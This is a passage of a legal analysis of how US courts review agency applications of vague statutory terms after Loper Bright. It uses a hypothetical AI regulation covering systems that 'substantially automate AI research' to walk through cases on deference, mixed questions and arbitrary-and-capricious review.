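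This account gives a clear answer in some cases where Stephenson's test does not. If the statute told the agency to "issue rules identifying systems that substantially automate AI research", the agency would have specific authority and the court would defer. If the agency relied on a general power to make rules "to carry out this Act", the court would decide for itself what "substantially" means. But the account concerns rules, so an agency that issued an order about system X would need another basis for deference. *Gray* and *Hearst* both involved orders of that kind.

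### The case for independent review

Mulvey, the lawyer for fishing companies in *Loper Bright*, responds to Stephenson in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?* (2026). Mulvey argues that courts should defer only when Congress has expressly given an agency discretion or expressly limited judicial review. In Mulvey's view, inferring a delegation from imprecise words would bring back the reasoning of *Chevron*, which also treated unclear statutes as grants of power, and would let judges avoid difficult questions of interpretation by saying that Congress had left them to the agency.

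Mulvey relies partly on *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland* (2024), in which a man facing deportation had to show that his removal would cause his family "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship". Judge Amul Thapar of the Sixth Circuit wrote that broad language alone does not delegate authority to an agency. A word like "appropriate" does so only when the statute adds, for instance, that the agency "finds" something appropriate or acts in its own "judgment". Thapar observed that the statutes *Loper Bright* cited as examples all contain wording of that kind.

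The invented AI statute contains nothing similar. Under Thapar's approach, the court would have no basis for finding a delegation and would decide what "substantially" means without deferring to the agency.

Mulvey also doubts that *Gray* and *Hearst* amount to a doctrine. The Court followed them in some cases and ignored them in others, so they may be anomalies. Even if they are not, they arguably involved express delegations, since Congress had told the agencies to decide individual cases after a hearing.

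Mulvey and Pepson add that a court that recognizes a delegation is interpreting the statute, and that the agency's opinion on that question deserves no special weight. They also worry that deference could return under other names. They criticize the Ninth Circuit for beginning a 2024 decision by asking how much respect the agency's interpretation deserved, instead of starting with the words of the statute.

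Some companies have gone further in court. The casino operator NP Red Rock argued in a case against the National Labor Relations Board that *Loper Bright* ended deference to an agency's application of the law as well as to its interpretation. On that view, a judge would decide afresh whether 20% is substantial, even if Congress had told the agency to apply the term. The federal government has called such a rule unworkable, most recently in *Urias-Orellana*, arguing that courts would second-guess nearly every decision by almost every agency.

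Stephenson concedes that *Loper Bright* could be read to recognize only explicit delegations, but does not think this is the best reading. The article argues that a judge can err by deferring on a true question of law, which gives up part of the judicial role, or by overriding an agency on a matter that Congress assigned to it, which takes over part of the executive's role. Stephenson also denies that the presumption would restore *Chevron*, because *Chevron* covered every kind of ambiguity, including abstract questions that *Gray* leaves to courts. The net neutrality dispute, for instance, looks like a choice between two legal categories, so a court using Stephenson's test could decide it independently, as the Sixth Circuit did.

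The two sides disagree less in practice than their language suggests. Mulvey accepts that the coal and labor statutes, by telling an agency to sort cases, may have expressly delegated power. If so, both sides might accept the verb "determine" as sufficient. They would still disagree about statutes like the invented one, where the agency's power to sort cases must be inferred.

Mulvey's strongest argument is that Congress can easily write "in the judgment of the agency" and often does, so a court may reasonably notice when it has not. But a court that refuses to infer a delegation must draw the line itself, and the statute's text does not help it choose between 15% and 25%.

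### Seven County on "detailed", "significant" and "feasible"

Since *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court has given some support to deference on words of degree. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a planned 88-mile crude-oil railway in Utah. A federal environmental law required the agency reviewing the project to prepare a "detailed" report on its effects. The report ran to more than 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit found that the agency had not examined closely enough how the railway might increase oil drilling and refining elsewhere. All eight Supreme Court justices who took part voted to reverse.

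Justice Kavanaugh, who had joined the *Loper Bright* majority, wrote for five justices. In the central passage, which Mulvey and Pepson quote, he explained that the meaning of "detailed" is a question of law for a court, but whether a particular report is detailed enough depends mainly on facts and "itself requires the exercise of agency discretion". He also told courts to respect an agency's judgment about which environmental effects are "significant" and which alternatives are "feasible".

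Stephenson reads this as recognizing that such terms delegate power to the agency. "Significant" is very close to "substantial", so an AI agency would cite the case prominently. It would argue that the court may define "substantially", but that the agency should judge whether 20% is substantial at this laboratory.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation article reads the case more narrowly. In its view, the justices were deciding whether the agency had properly left particular details out of a report that Congress had expressly authorized and directed agencies to prepare. The Court also relied on an older rule of deference to agencies' scientific predictions.

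A developer has another way to distinguish the case. The environmental law required the agency to study the railway's effects but did not forbid the project, however bad those effects might be. The hypothetical AI statute stops a company from building its next model. Judges may be more willing to let an agency decide whether its own report is long enough than whether a private company must stop work. Still, the opinion separates the meaning of a word from its application almost exactly as the AI agency would want.

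### Two decisions from the D.C. Circuit

Two disputes that Stephenson listed in early 2026 as likely tests of these theories have since ended. The agency won both, but neither decision settled when a court should find an implied delegation.

The D.C. Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. EPA* (2026) concerned PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting chemicals used in products such as cookware and firefighting foam. CERCLA, a federal cleanup law, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to designate as hazardous any substance that "may present substantial danger" when someone releases it into the environment. The EPA designated both chemicals in 2024, and seven industry groups sued.

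This statute looks like a good candidate for Stephenson's presumption because it orders an agency to sort substances under an imprecise phrase. The EPA argued in its brief that the law delegated that decision to it. The industry groups wanted the court to interpret the phrase independently and to require proof that a release will cause substantial danger.

The judges consulted dictionaries from around 1980, when Congress passed the law, and concluded that "may" refers to a possibility. They therefore found, "without deference to EPA's view", that the agency had the best reading. The industry groups had warned that such a loose reading would let the agency designate table salt. The court answered that "substantial danger" limits the agency because the risk must be "both serious and real".

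The court then declined to define the boundaries of "substantial danger", because the industry groups did not dispute that the two chemicals met the standard. The agency had cited dozens of studies linking them to cancer and other harms. The decision is equally consistent with Stephenson's view, under which a court interprets "may" for itself, and with Mulvey's. The parties never disputed the part of the phrase that most resembles "substantially automates".

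An AI developer would be much less likely to concede that point. It would argue that 20% is not substantial, which would force the court to decide who draws the line. It could also argue that the requirement that the danger be serious rules out any reading under which a small but real amount of automation is enough.

The decision may help the AI agency on a constitutional question. The industry groups claimed that the EPA's reading would give it an unconstitutional amount of power. Under current Supreme Court doctrine, Congress may delegate a decision if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and some boundaries. The court held that the danger standard easily passed. A developer could argue that "substantially automates AI research" meets this test less clearly because it does not mention any harm. The agency would answer that the safety plan requirement makes the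 purpose clear enough. Courts very rarely strike down a statute on this ground, so the agency would probably win.

In the second case, the Copyright Office refused to register a sculpture designed by Bruce Munro because it found the combination of familiar shapes not creative enough for copyright. The judges loosely described the sculpture as a filament inside a glass orb. A trial court upheld the refusal three months before the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*. Munro then asked the appeals court to send the case back to be reconsidered, arguing that judges now had to decide for themselves what "originality" means.

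In *Munro v. U.S. Copyright Office* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected the request in a few sentences. The judges wrote that *Loper Bright* governs how courts interpret ambiguous statutes and does not help someone who challenges "the application of undisputed legal principles" to particular facts. They reviewed the Office's decision only for abuse of discretion and found none.

An AI agency would hope for that response once a court had settled what "substantially" means. The agency would say that the legal principle was no longer in dispute and that the developer was objecting only to its application. But the decision carries little weight because the court did not publish it as a precedent, which under that court's rules means the judges saw no precedential value in it. A developer would also try to keep the legal principle in dispute by insisting that "substantially" means "in the main".

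The judges in *Munro* did not look for a delegation in the Copyright Act either. They took the deferential standard from their own earlier copyright cases and treated the question as one of applying law to facts. An AI agency might therefore get deference on the 20% figure without showing that Congress had delegated anything, if it persuades the court that the question is mostly factual.

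## Classifying the application of the definition to the facts

Suppose the court has decided that "substantially" means "to a considerable degree" and that the statute measures automation by research hours. Suppose it also accepts the agency's estimate that system X has automated 20% of those hours. The remaining question is whether 20% is considerable. If Congress delegated that question to the agency, the agency decides it within reasonable limits. Otherwise, the court must classify the question as one of law or fact, because the APA has no separate rule for mixed questions.

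Appeals courts have long faced the same problem with trial judges' decisions, because they review legal conclusions de novo and factual findings with deference. Their current test for mixed questions of law and fact comes from a bankruptcy case involving a retired surgeon.

### The test from Lakeridge

The U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018) concerned a company that owed more than $10 million to U.S. Bank and $2.76 million to its own owner. The company filed for bankruptcy and proposed a plan that would have reduced both creditors' rights. The bank rejected the plan, but a court could still approve it if another class of creditors agreed. Bankruptcy law doesn't count the consent of an "insider", and the owner plainly was one, so Kathleen Bartlett, who sat on the owner's board, offered the owner's claim to Robert Rabkin, a surgeon, for $5,000. Rabkin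 bought it and agreed to the plan. Bartlett and Rabkin were in a romantic relationship, and the bank argued that this made Rabkin an insider too.

Under the appeals court's test, Rabkin could be an insider only if the sale was not at arm's length, meaning that the two sides had not dealt as strangers would. The bankruptcy judge found that Rabkin had bought the claim as a speculative investment and that the couple kept separate homes and finances. The judge concluded from these findings that the sale was at arm's length.

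Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, divided the judge's work into three parts. The first is choosing the legal test, a question of law that an appeals court reviews de novo. The second is finding the historical facts, or who did what and why, which an appeals court leaves alone unless the judge clearly erred. The third is deciding whether those facts satisfy the test, and the bank and the company disagreed only about this part.

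Kagan wrote that mixed questions "are not all alike". Some require a court to develop a broad legal standard in ways that will guide later cases, and appeals courts should usually decide those de novo. Others require a judge to weigh evidence and assess witnesses, and appeals courts should usually defer on those. The standard of review for a mixed question depends on "whether answering it entails primarily ...".

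The question about Rabkin was mostly factual. The bankruptcy judge had heard the witnesses and knew the record best. Courts had also applied the idea of an arm's-length sale for decades without needing to elaborate on it, so another appeals court ruling would have given later judges little guidance.

For system X, the classification depends on how much work remains once the court has accepted the 20% figure. If the court only has to decide whether 20% of research hours is substantial, the work looks legal, because nobody has to weigh evidence and every laboratory could use the answer. Courts would also probably need to develop the meaning of "substantially automates AI research" in the first few cases, because the phrase, unlike "arm's length", would be new.

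The agency would reply that the 20% figure leaves out relevant details. The 200 hours in every 1,000 that system X has taken over might have been spent on routine scripts or on the hardest experiments. Staff might spend 50 hours checking the results or almost none, and the share might have held for a year or for one unusual month. Whether this amounts to considerable automation depends on these details, which differ between laboratories. Kagan, quoting *Pierce*, described such details as "multifarious, fleeting, special, narrow facts that utterly resist generalization".

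A footnote in *Lakeridge* limits how far the agency can take this argument. An appeals court still reviews de novo whether the judge below misunderstood the legal test or devised a "novel multi-factor test" for applying it. If the agency said it would judge automation by difficulty, duration and checking time, a developer could ask the court to decide de novo whether the statute allows those factors. The court would defer only on how the agency weighed the permitted factors.

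Justice Sotomayor, joined by three other justices, added that the standard of review depends on the legal test. Congress had listed certain insiders, including relatives of some company officers. If the test were to compare Rabkin with the people on that list, the comparison might involve more legal work, so appeals courts might owe the bankruptcy judge less deference. An AI statute that listed examples of covered systems could have a similar effect, because a judge can compare system X with a listed example much as judges compare precedents.

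### Using the test on an agency's decision

*Lakeridge* was about how trial and appeals courts divide their work. Because a trial judge is as able to interpret a statute as an appeals judge, the Supreme Court could divide the work by asking which court was in the better position to do it. But when a court reviews an agency's decision, section 706 of the APA already assigns questions of law to the court, so a developer could argue that this test does not apply.

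The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025) weakens that argument. The Department of Veterans Affairs must give a veteran the benefit of the doubt when the evidence on an issue is in "approximate balance". Joshua Bufkin, an Air Force veteran, claimed benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed the disorder, two found that he did not have it, and a fourth thought he did but said other doctors might disagree. The department's appeals board noted that the doctor who made the firm diagnosis had not seen Bufkin's military or medical records, found one of the opposing reports especially persuasive, and gave no weight to letters from his wife and mother. It concluded that the evidence was not closely balanced.

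Bufkin wanted the reviewing court to decide for itself whether the evidence was in approximate balance. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, accepted that the board's conclusion was partly legal, because the board had to compare the evidence with a statutory standard. But the determination was mostly factual, so the court could overturn it only for clear error. A veteran who argued that the board had misunderstood what "approximate balance" means would still get de novo review.

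In *Bufkin*, Justice Thomas used the *Lakeridge* test even though an agency had made the decision. The review provision in that case was modeled on section 706 and required the court to decide relevant questions of law. An AI agency would cite *Bufkin* for both reasons. The developer could answer that the majority never discussed *Loper Bright* and that the reviewing court was a specialized tribunal for veterans' claims rather than an ordinary federal court.

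*Bufkin* fits the AI case well if the agency's expert says 20% and the developer's says 12.5%, because the agency then has to decide which expert to believe, much as the board did with the doctors. *Bufkin* fits less well once both sides accept 20%. "Approximate balance" describes the evidence, so applying it requires weighing evidence, whereas "substantially" describes how much work the system does, and a judge can decide whether an agreed amount is substantial without weighing evidence.

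Thomas also explained why courts decide for themselves whether the police had probable cause for a search. Probable cause is a constitutional standard, it depends on what a hypothetical reasonable person could have concluded, and courts refine it from case to case so that officers know what they may do. If an agency built the reasonable person from *Pierce* into its definition, the mixed question would look more like probable cause, and the agency might lose deference on it.

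Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch, who often disagrees with her about agencies. She thought the majority had deferred too much, because the board's conclusion was just like other mixed questions that courts have long reviewed de novo.

### Disputed facts and agreed facts

The Supreme Court dealt with a word of degree in an agency case long before *Lakeridge*. *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) concerned a dam the Army Corps of Engineers was building in Oregon. Federal environmental rules required the Corps to add to its report on the dam if "significant" new information appeared. Opponents produced a memorandum by two state biologists and a federal soil survey, suggesting that the dam would harm fish more than the Corps had expected. The Corps asked other experts to review the material and decided it was not significant enough to require a new report.

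The opponents argued that whether information is "significant" is a legal question for the court. The justices unanimously disagreed. They pointed out that the two sides were arguing about whether the new information was accurate and how much it added to what the Corps knew, not about the meaning of "significant" or how to apply it "to settled facts". When specialists disagree on such points, an agency may rely on its own qualified experts even if a court finds opposing views more persuasive. The Court therefore used arbitrary-and-capricious review.

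*Marsh* is probably an agency's most useful precedent on a word like "substantially", as long as the experts disagree. It would help the agency much less if the developer accepted the 20% figure, because the Court expressly distinguished the factual dispute before it from the application of a standard to settled facts.

Some cases treat that kind of application as law. In *Icicle Seafoods v. Worthington* (1986), workers who maintained machinery on a floating fish-processing plant claimed overtime, and their employer argued that they were "seamen", whom the overtime law did not cover. The Court explained that how the workers spent their time was a question of fact, but whether those activities excluded them from overtime was a question of law. A developer would want to rely on this case, because system X's share of research hours is also a fact about how working time is spent. Labor Department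 guidance on the same exemption treated non-seaman work as "substantial" only when it took up more than 20 percent of an employee's time, and system X's share would not quite exceed that.

In its brief in *Urias-Orellana*, the Department of Justice read *Icicle Seafoods* more narrowly, as a dispute over the legal standard for an undefined term. The Court's short explanation in *Icicle Seafoods* supports the developer's reading better than the government's, but *Lakeridge* and *Bufkin* are more recent and give fuller reasons.

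A technical subject does not make a mixed question factual either. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court considered whether Google had made "fair use" of about 11,500 lines of Oracle's computer code. It accepted the jury's findings on the underlying facts but held that judges decide de novo whether those facts amount to fair use. The Department of Justice attributes this result to the history of fair use, a doctrine that judges created and still develop case by case. That explanation would favor the agency on "substantially automates AI research", because Congress would have invented the phrase, although judges may also have to develop a new statutory phrase in the same way.

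### A question of law for one purpose only

Two immigration decisions seem at first to strongly support the developer. The law bars courts from reviewing many deportation orders but makes an exception for "questions of law". In *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020), two men asked the immigration authorities to reopen their cases after the deadline. They could get extra time only if they had been diligent. The facts were settled, and the Supreme Court held that whether they amounted to diligence was a "question of law", so a court could hear the case.

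The Court's reasons were specific to the statute. According to the Department of Justice, the Court relied on a general presumption that people can challenge official decisions in court. It also noted that Congress meant the exception to replace habeas corpus, an older procedure for challenging detention that had ordinarily covered mixed questions.

In *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024), the Court extended this approach to a much more factual question. Situ Kamu Wilkinson could avoid deportation only by showing that it would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to a close relative, his young son with severe asthma. An immigration judge accepted much of the evidence but decided that the hardship was not great enough. According to SCOTUSblog's *Wilkinson v. Garland*, the justices held, six to three, that whether the hardship met the standard was also a reviewable question of law.

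The victory was limited, because a court that may review a decision does not necessarily review it de novo. Mermelstein quotes *Wilkinson* on this point: "Because this mixed question is primarily factual, that review is deferential." The Ninth Circuit's *Nemesio Rodriguez-Patlan v. Pamela Bondi* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that a question does not become one of fact just because a court must immerse itself in facts to answer it.

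Suppose an AI statute barred court review of threshold determinations except on "questions of law". Under these two cases, the developer could probably still ask a court whether 20% is considerable, but it could not ask the court to reconsider whether the right figure was 20% or 12.5%. The court might well defer on the first question.

### Urias-Orellana v. Bondi

*Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) is the U.S. Supreme Court's most recent decision on how courts should review an agency's application of a legal standard to agreed facts. Douglas Humberto Urias-Orellana, his wife and their child left El Salvador in 2021 and applied for asylum in the United States. To qualify, he had to show past "persecution" or a well-founded fear of it.

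Urias-Orellana testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers in 2016 and vowed to kill the whole family. The family moved several times within El Salvador. Masked, armed men twice demanded money from Urias-Orellana and threatened that he would end up like his brothers or die. On a later visit to his hometown, men struck him three times in the chest and threatened him again. But the family lived undisturbed in one town for about two and a half years.

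The immigration judge believed this account. But under the First Circuit's rule, a death threat counts as past persecution only if it is frightening enough to cause "significant actual suffering or harm". The judge found no medical or psychological evidence of such suffering and denied asylum, and the Board of Immigration Appeals agreed. In court, the family accepted the First Circuit's rule and argued only that the undisputed facts satisfied it, which left almost nothing in dispute except the mixed question.

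The appeals courts split six to five on how to review such decisions. Six claimed to decide the legal part de novo, but according to a footnote in the Supreme Court's opinion, all six had sometimes deferred on the whole determination. Even judges who thought it was correct to separate the legal part from the rest had trouble doing so consistently.

Justice Jackson, who had dissented in *Bufkin* a year earlier, wrote the unanimous opinion for the government. Immigration law makes the agency's "findings of fact" conclusive "unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude to the contrary". The Court had already read that clause to require substantial-evidence review of facts. It now held that the clause also covers the agency's decision whether those facts amount to persecution.

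Jackson acknowledged that the decision involves more than facts, but relied mainly on the history of the clause. In *INS v. Elias-Zacarias* (1992), the Court had applied a similar standard to an entire asylum determination. Four years later, Congress passed a law that generally restricted court review of immigration decisions and included the current clause, whose wording is close to that of the opinion. Jackson concluded that Congress had adopted the Court's approach.

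Jackson added a practical reason. An asylum decision depends mostly on what happened to the applicant, and even a judge who accepts the applicant's testimony has first had to decide that the applicant is credible. An AI agency could similarly argue that, even if the developer accepts the 20% figure in court, the agency had to decide which time logs to trust before it had a figure.

The case left the meaning of persecution to the courts. The government agreed that courts review "purely legal questions about the appropriate standard" de novo. If the family had challenged the First Circuit's rule on death threats instead of accepting it, the court would have reviewed that point without deference.

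Valdez criticizes Jackson's use of the 1992 case because it concerned the persecutors' motives, which courts had generally treated as pure fact, and not whether the harm was serious enough to be persecution. But Valdez goes too far in describing the new decision as holding that the question is strictly factual, because Jackson called the determination "mixed" and held that Congress wanted courts to defer anyway.

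Sarah Paoletti, a law professor, makes a different criticism in The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026). Two months after *Urias-Orellana*, the Board of Immigration Appeals reversed an immigration judge who had protected a transgender woman from deportation to Jamaica. The Board said it reviews "legal determinations as to whether the mistreatment constitutes torture de novo". Paoletti finds it inconsistent that the government treats applying a standard to facts as legal work when its own board wants to overturn a judge, but asks courts for deference on similar work.

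The Department of Justice had answered a version of this point in its brief, arguing that how an agency organizes its internal appeals does not determine what courts must do, and that the regulation calls such decisions matters of "judgment", not law. The answer is reasonable, but an AI agency could avoid the problem. If a staff panel assesses system X and the agency's head then reviews the panel's work, neither should describe the 20% decision as a legal determination.

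### Statutes that do not mandate deference

The family's lawyers also argued that *Loper Bright* requires courts to decide de novo whether undisputed facts amount to persecution. Jackson wrote in a footnote that the Court did not need to address this argument, because *Loper Bright* does not apply "when a particular statute" mandates deferential review, and the immigration statute does.

The invented AI statute has no such clause, so the developer of system X can still make the argument. Michael Pepson writes in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* (2026) that the issue will have to wait for another case. Pepson adds that nobody yet knows how clearly a statute must require deference before a court will treat *Loper Bright* as inapplicable.

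The developer would first cite the opening sentence of section 706, which has the court decide "all relevant questions of law". It would add that *Guerrero-Lasprilla* and *Wilkinson* both treated the application of a standard to settled facts as a question of law. The agency would cite a later part of section 706, which applies the deferential standards to an agency's "findings, and conclusions". A decision that 20% is considerable is a conclusion in the ordinary sense. The developer could reply that a court must also set aside conclusions that are "not in accordance with law", but that leaves open whether the decision is a question of law.

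The Department of Justice argues more broadly that *Loper Bright* concerned pure questions of law and left alone the older rule that courts defer on mixed questions that are mostly factual. It adds that the reasoning in *Lakeridge* also applies to agencies, because an agency often takes the place of a trial court and an appeals court reviews its work. *Bufkin* and *Wilkinson* support this position, as does the distinction in *Seven County* between defining a word and applying it. No Supreme Court decision since *Loper Bright* has adopted the opposite view.

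One of the government's arguments would be weaker for AI. The government stressed that immigration courts decide more than 200,000 asylum claims a year, most of which apply settled standards to different facts and produce no new law. An AI agency might make only five determinations a year, each about one of a handful of leading laboratories, and the other laboratories would study each determination for guidance. Under *Lakeridge*, that is a reason for courts to decide the question themselves.

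Appeals courts have mostly deferred since *Loper Bright*, but few of their decisions settle the question for an ordinary statute. In *Gonzalez-Juarez v. Bondi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit chose substantial-evidence review for the hardship question that the Supreme Court had considered in *Wilkinson*, but the immigration clause on findings of fact governed both cases. The D.C. Circuit's 2026 decision on Munro's sculpture is closer to the AI example because the judges deferred without relying on a special clause, though it carries little weight as precedent.

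### Twenty right whales

A dispute about an offshore wind farm is the closest technical parallel to the 20% figure. Vineyard Wind planned to drive turbine foundations into the seabed about 15 miles from Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts. The noise would disturb North Atlantic right whales, of which only 368 remained in 2019. Federal law protects the whales from harassment but lets the government authorize the incidental harassment of "small numbers" of them if the effect on the species is negligible. The National Marine Fisheries Service allowed the project to disturb at most 20:

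20 / 368 = 0.054, or 5.4%

Thomas Melone, a part-time island resident who owned two solar companies, sued, arguing that 5.4% of an endangered species is not a "small number" in the ordinary sense. The trial court treated this as a dispute over statutory interpretation and upheld the agency under *Chevron*. In April 2024, two months before *Loper Bright*, the First Circuit also upheld the agency but said it did not need to defer to any agency interpretation. Judge Kayatta wrote that the agency had applied its scientific expertise to quantify the harassment, and the court reviewed the decision under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

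The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, also titled *Melone v. Coit*, traces how the government's arguments changed. In October 2022, the government claimed *Chevron* deference for its "interpretation" of "small numbers". The next month, the fishing companies asked the Supreme Court to hear *Loper Bright*. In its next brief, the government did not cite *Chevron* and argued that the agency had the best reading of the statute. At the First Circuit, it argued that the agency had not interpreted anything and had only made a "fact-bound determination".

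The agency had told the trial court that its general policy was to treat up to a third of a population as a small number, which would have allowed the project to disturb 122 right whales. Melone argued that this policy misread the statute. On appeal, the agency replied that the permit had never relied on the policy, and the judges declined to consider whether it was lawful. The remaining dispute was only about whether 20 whales was a small number.

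According to the *Melone v. Coit* comment, the First Circuit seems to have expected the end of *Chevron* and reclassified a legal question as a factual one. The comment warns that agencies now have good reason to present their decisions as something other than interpretation, and that the Supreme Court may police such attempts. It also doubts that the justices would let courts classify an agency's decisions by asking who is better placed to make them. An agency will nearly always know more about whales than a judge does, so that approach would come close to reviving *Chevron*. *Bufkin* makes this prediction somewhat less likely to be correct, because the Court there applied the *Lakeridge* test to an agency's decision.

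The criticism of the First Circuit is fair, because science can establish how many whales will hear the noise and how it will affect them, but not whether 5.4% is "small". The judges supported their conclusion by citing an earlier decision in which a federal court in Alaska accepted 10% of a whale population as a small number. If one court's view of 10% helps another court decide about 5.4%, the question is at least partly general, as questions of law are.

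The agency regulating system X would still value the precedent because the judges deferred on a word of degree even though Melone did not dispute that the permit covered 20 of 368 whales, or 5.4%. Apart from the date, the developer's best answer is that the judges may have agreed with the agency rather than deferred to it. They said they had no need to defer to its interpretation, and few people would call 5.4% a large share. A court might examine 20% more closely, since it is neither obviously considerable nor obviously slight.

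The case also shows a drawback of general rules. If the AI agency announces that any system above 15% of research hours is covered, a developer can attack the rule as an interpretation, and the court will review it de novo unless Congress delegated the power to draw that line. If the agency decides only that 20% is "considerable" at a particular laboratory, it has a better claim to deference. However, an early and consistent rule also earns *Skidmore* respect. An agency that decides each case separately may also struggle to explain why 20% was enough at one laboratory when 22% was not at another, which invites a challenge that it acted arbitrarily.

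### Signs that point each way

Lawyers for both sides can influence how a court classifies the 20% question by choosing what to dispute and how to describe it. The table applies the cases to different versions of the dispute over system X, assuming Congress neither delegated the authority to draw the line nor required deference.

| What the parties dispute | Probable review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
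| Whether the share is 20% or 12.5% | Deferential | Experts disagree about the facts, as in *Marsh* |
| Whether 20% at this laboratory is considerable, given how staff use and check the code | Probably deferential | The answer requires weighing many details, as in *Lakeridge* |
| Whether 20% of research hours can ever be considerable, with every fact agreed | Probably de novo | The answer would apply to every laboratory |
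| Whether any system above 15% is covered | De novo | The agency has announced a rule for a whole class |
| Whether the agency may consider how difficult the code was to write | De novo | The dispute concerns the legal test, not its application |

Agreement about the facts is the developer's strongest sign that the question is legal, but it does not guarantee de novo review. The facts were undisputed in *Urias-Orellana* and largely agreed in *Melone*, and the courts deferred to the agency in both. The developer should also explain why the answer matters beyond its own laboratory. For example, it could argue that most leading companies use a coding assistant about as heavily as its own staff use system X, so the court would in effect be deciding for the whole industry.

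The agency would try to keep its order focused on one system, describing what system X does at this laboratory, which experts the agency believed and why, and how these details together led to its conclusion. An order that said only "20% is substantial" would give the court few factual findings to defer to. The agency would also need to limit how many considerations it lists, because a long list starts to look like a new legal test.

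A court may also divide the mixed question in two. It could decide de novo that 20% of research hours can be considerable in some circumstances, then defer to the agency on whether those circumstances existed at this laboratory. *Lakeridge* permits this because an appeals court may refine a standard when lower courts need guidance and still defer on ordinary applications of it. Each such ruling would slightly reduce the agency's discretion. For example, if a later court held that 10% is never enough, no agency could find otherwise for any laboratory.

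## Reviewing the technical findings and predictions

Once a court treats part of the dispute over system X as factual, the developer has to show that the agency's finding was unreasonable. Companies still win some of these cases, often because the agency explained its decision badly rather than because its science was wrong.

### What the court reads and what it asks

The court reads the record the agency compiled, which for system X would include the code records, the time logs, the staff analysis and any expert report the developer submitted. In *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), the Supreme Court told judges to consider the whole record, including the evidence against the agency's finding.

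The agency can meet the substantial-evidence standard without overwhelming support. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert testified that many jobs remained open to a former construction worker seeking disability benefits, but refused to hand over the surveys behind that testimony because they contained clients' confidential information. Six justices held that the refusal did not automatically prevent the testimony from counting as substantial evidence. An AI agency may need to rely on that ruling if an outside evaluator will not release a laboratory's internal data.

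*Biestek* applied substantial-evidence review, but a court would probably review an informal finding about system X under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. This difference has little effect on how much factual support the finding needs. Antonin Scalia, then a D.C. Circuit judge, wrote in 1984 that both standards require the same amount.

A court also holds the agency to the reasons it gave at the time, under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Suppose the agency's order relies only on system X's 80% share of the code, and the court rules that the statute measures research hours. The government's lawyers cannot defend the order by arguing that 20% of research hours might also be enough.

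Bolinder (2026) argues that a court must first decide de novo what authority the agency has and how far it extends, and only then ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily. A judge who found the time logs convincing would still have to decide whether the statute concerns time.

When an agency loses, the court usually sends the matter back, and the agency may reach the same result with a better explanation. Courts sometimes leave the order in force in the meantime. A developer may still find the lawsuit worthwhile, because it could bring a few months' delay, which is a long time in an AI model's useful life.

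### Predictions at the frontiers of science

The U.S. Supreme Court made its strongest statement of deference in *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had made a table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel to use whenever it licensed a power plant. The table assumed that the most dangerous waste would never escape once it was sealed underground, although nobody had yet built a permanent repository for it. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the assumption hid a serious uncertainty, and the D.C. Circuit agreed.

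The justices unanimously reversed. Justice O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", as opposed to simple findings of fact, and that a court reviewing such a prediction must generally be "at its most deferential". A court may therefore defer more to an agency's forecast about system X than to its count of research hours, even though the forecast is much more likely to be wrong. Judges can check a forecast against little besides the agency's reasoning.

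O'Connor had other reasons for upholding the Commission, but an AI agency could not rely on all of them. The assumption was one line in a table with a limited purpose, and the Commission had made pessimistic estimates elsewhere in the table. Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* connects the result to those estimates and to the fact that the Commission disclosed how uncertain the science was. A forecast about system X, by contrast, might be the entire basis for stopping a laboratory's next model, with nothing elsewhere to offset an error. The agency could still disclose the uncertainty, as the Commission did.

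Jonathan Adler, a law professor, calls this treatment of agency science "super-deference". In *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (2021), he wrote that judicial deference is arguably at its peak on scientific and highly technical matters within an agency's expertise, though the paper's subtitle describes super-deference as sometimes "not so super".

### What makes a court set a finding aside

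The limits of deference come from *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided eighteen days after *Baltimore Gas*. The case concerned a federal rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or seatbelts that fastened automatically. The government had estimated that the rule would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Most manufacturers chose automatic belts that people could detach. In 1981, under a new president, the safety agency withdrew the rule, reasoning that many people would detach the belts and that the benefits had become too uncertain.

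All nine justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because it never considered requiring airbags alone. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. An ordinary belt must be fastened on every trip, but an automatic one keeps working until someone detaches it. The agency had not addressed that difference, even though drivers in existing studies used automatic belts much more often than ordinary ones.

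*State Farm* lists four grounds for setting a decision aside. The developer of system X could try all of them:

- The agency relied on a factor Congress did not want it to consider, such as the laboratory's market share.
- It entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem, such as the developer's evidence that system X writes only the easy code.
- Its explanation contradicted the evidence, for instance by finding that the code needed no human review when the time logs recorded 50 hours of checking.
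- Its conclusion was too implausible to be a difference of expert opinion.

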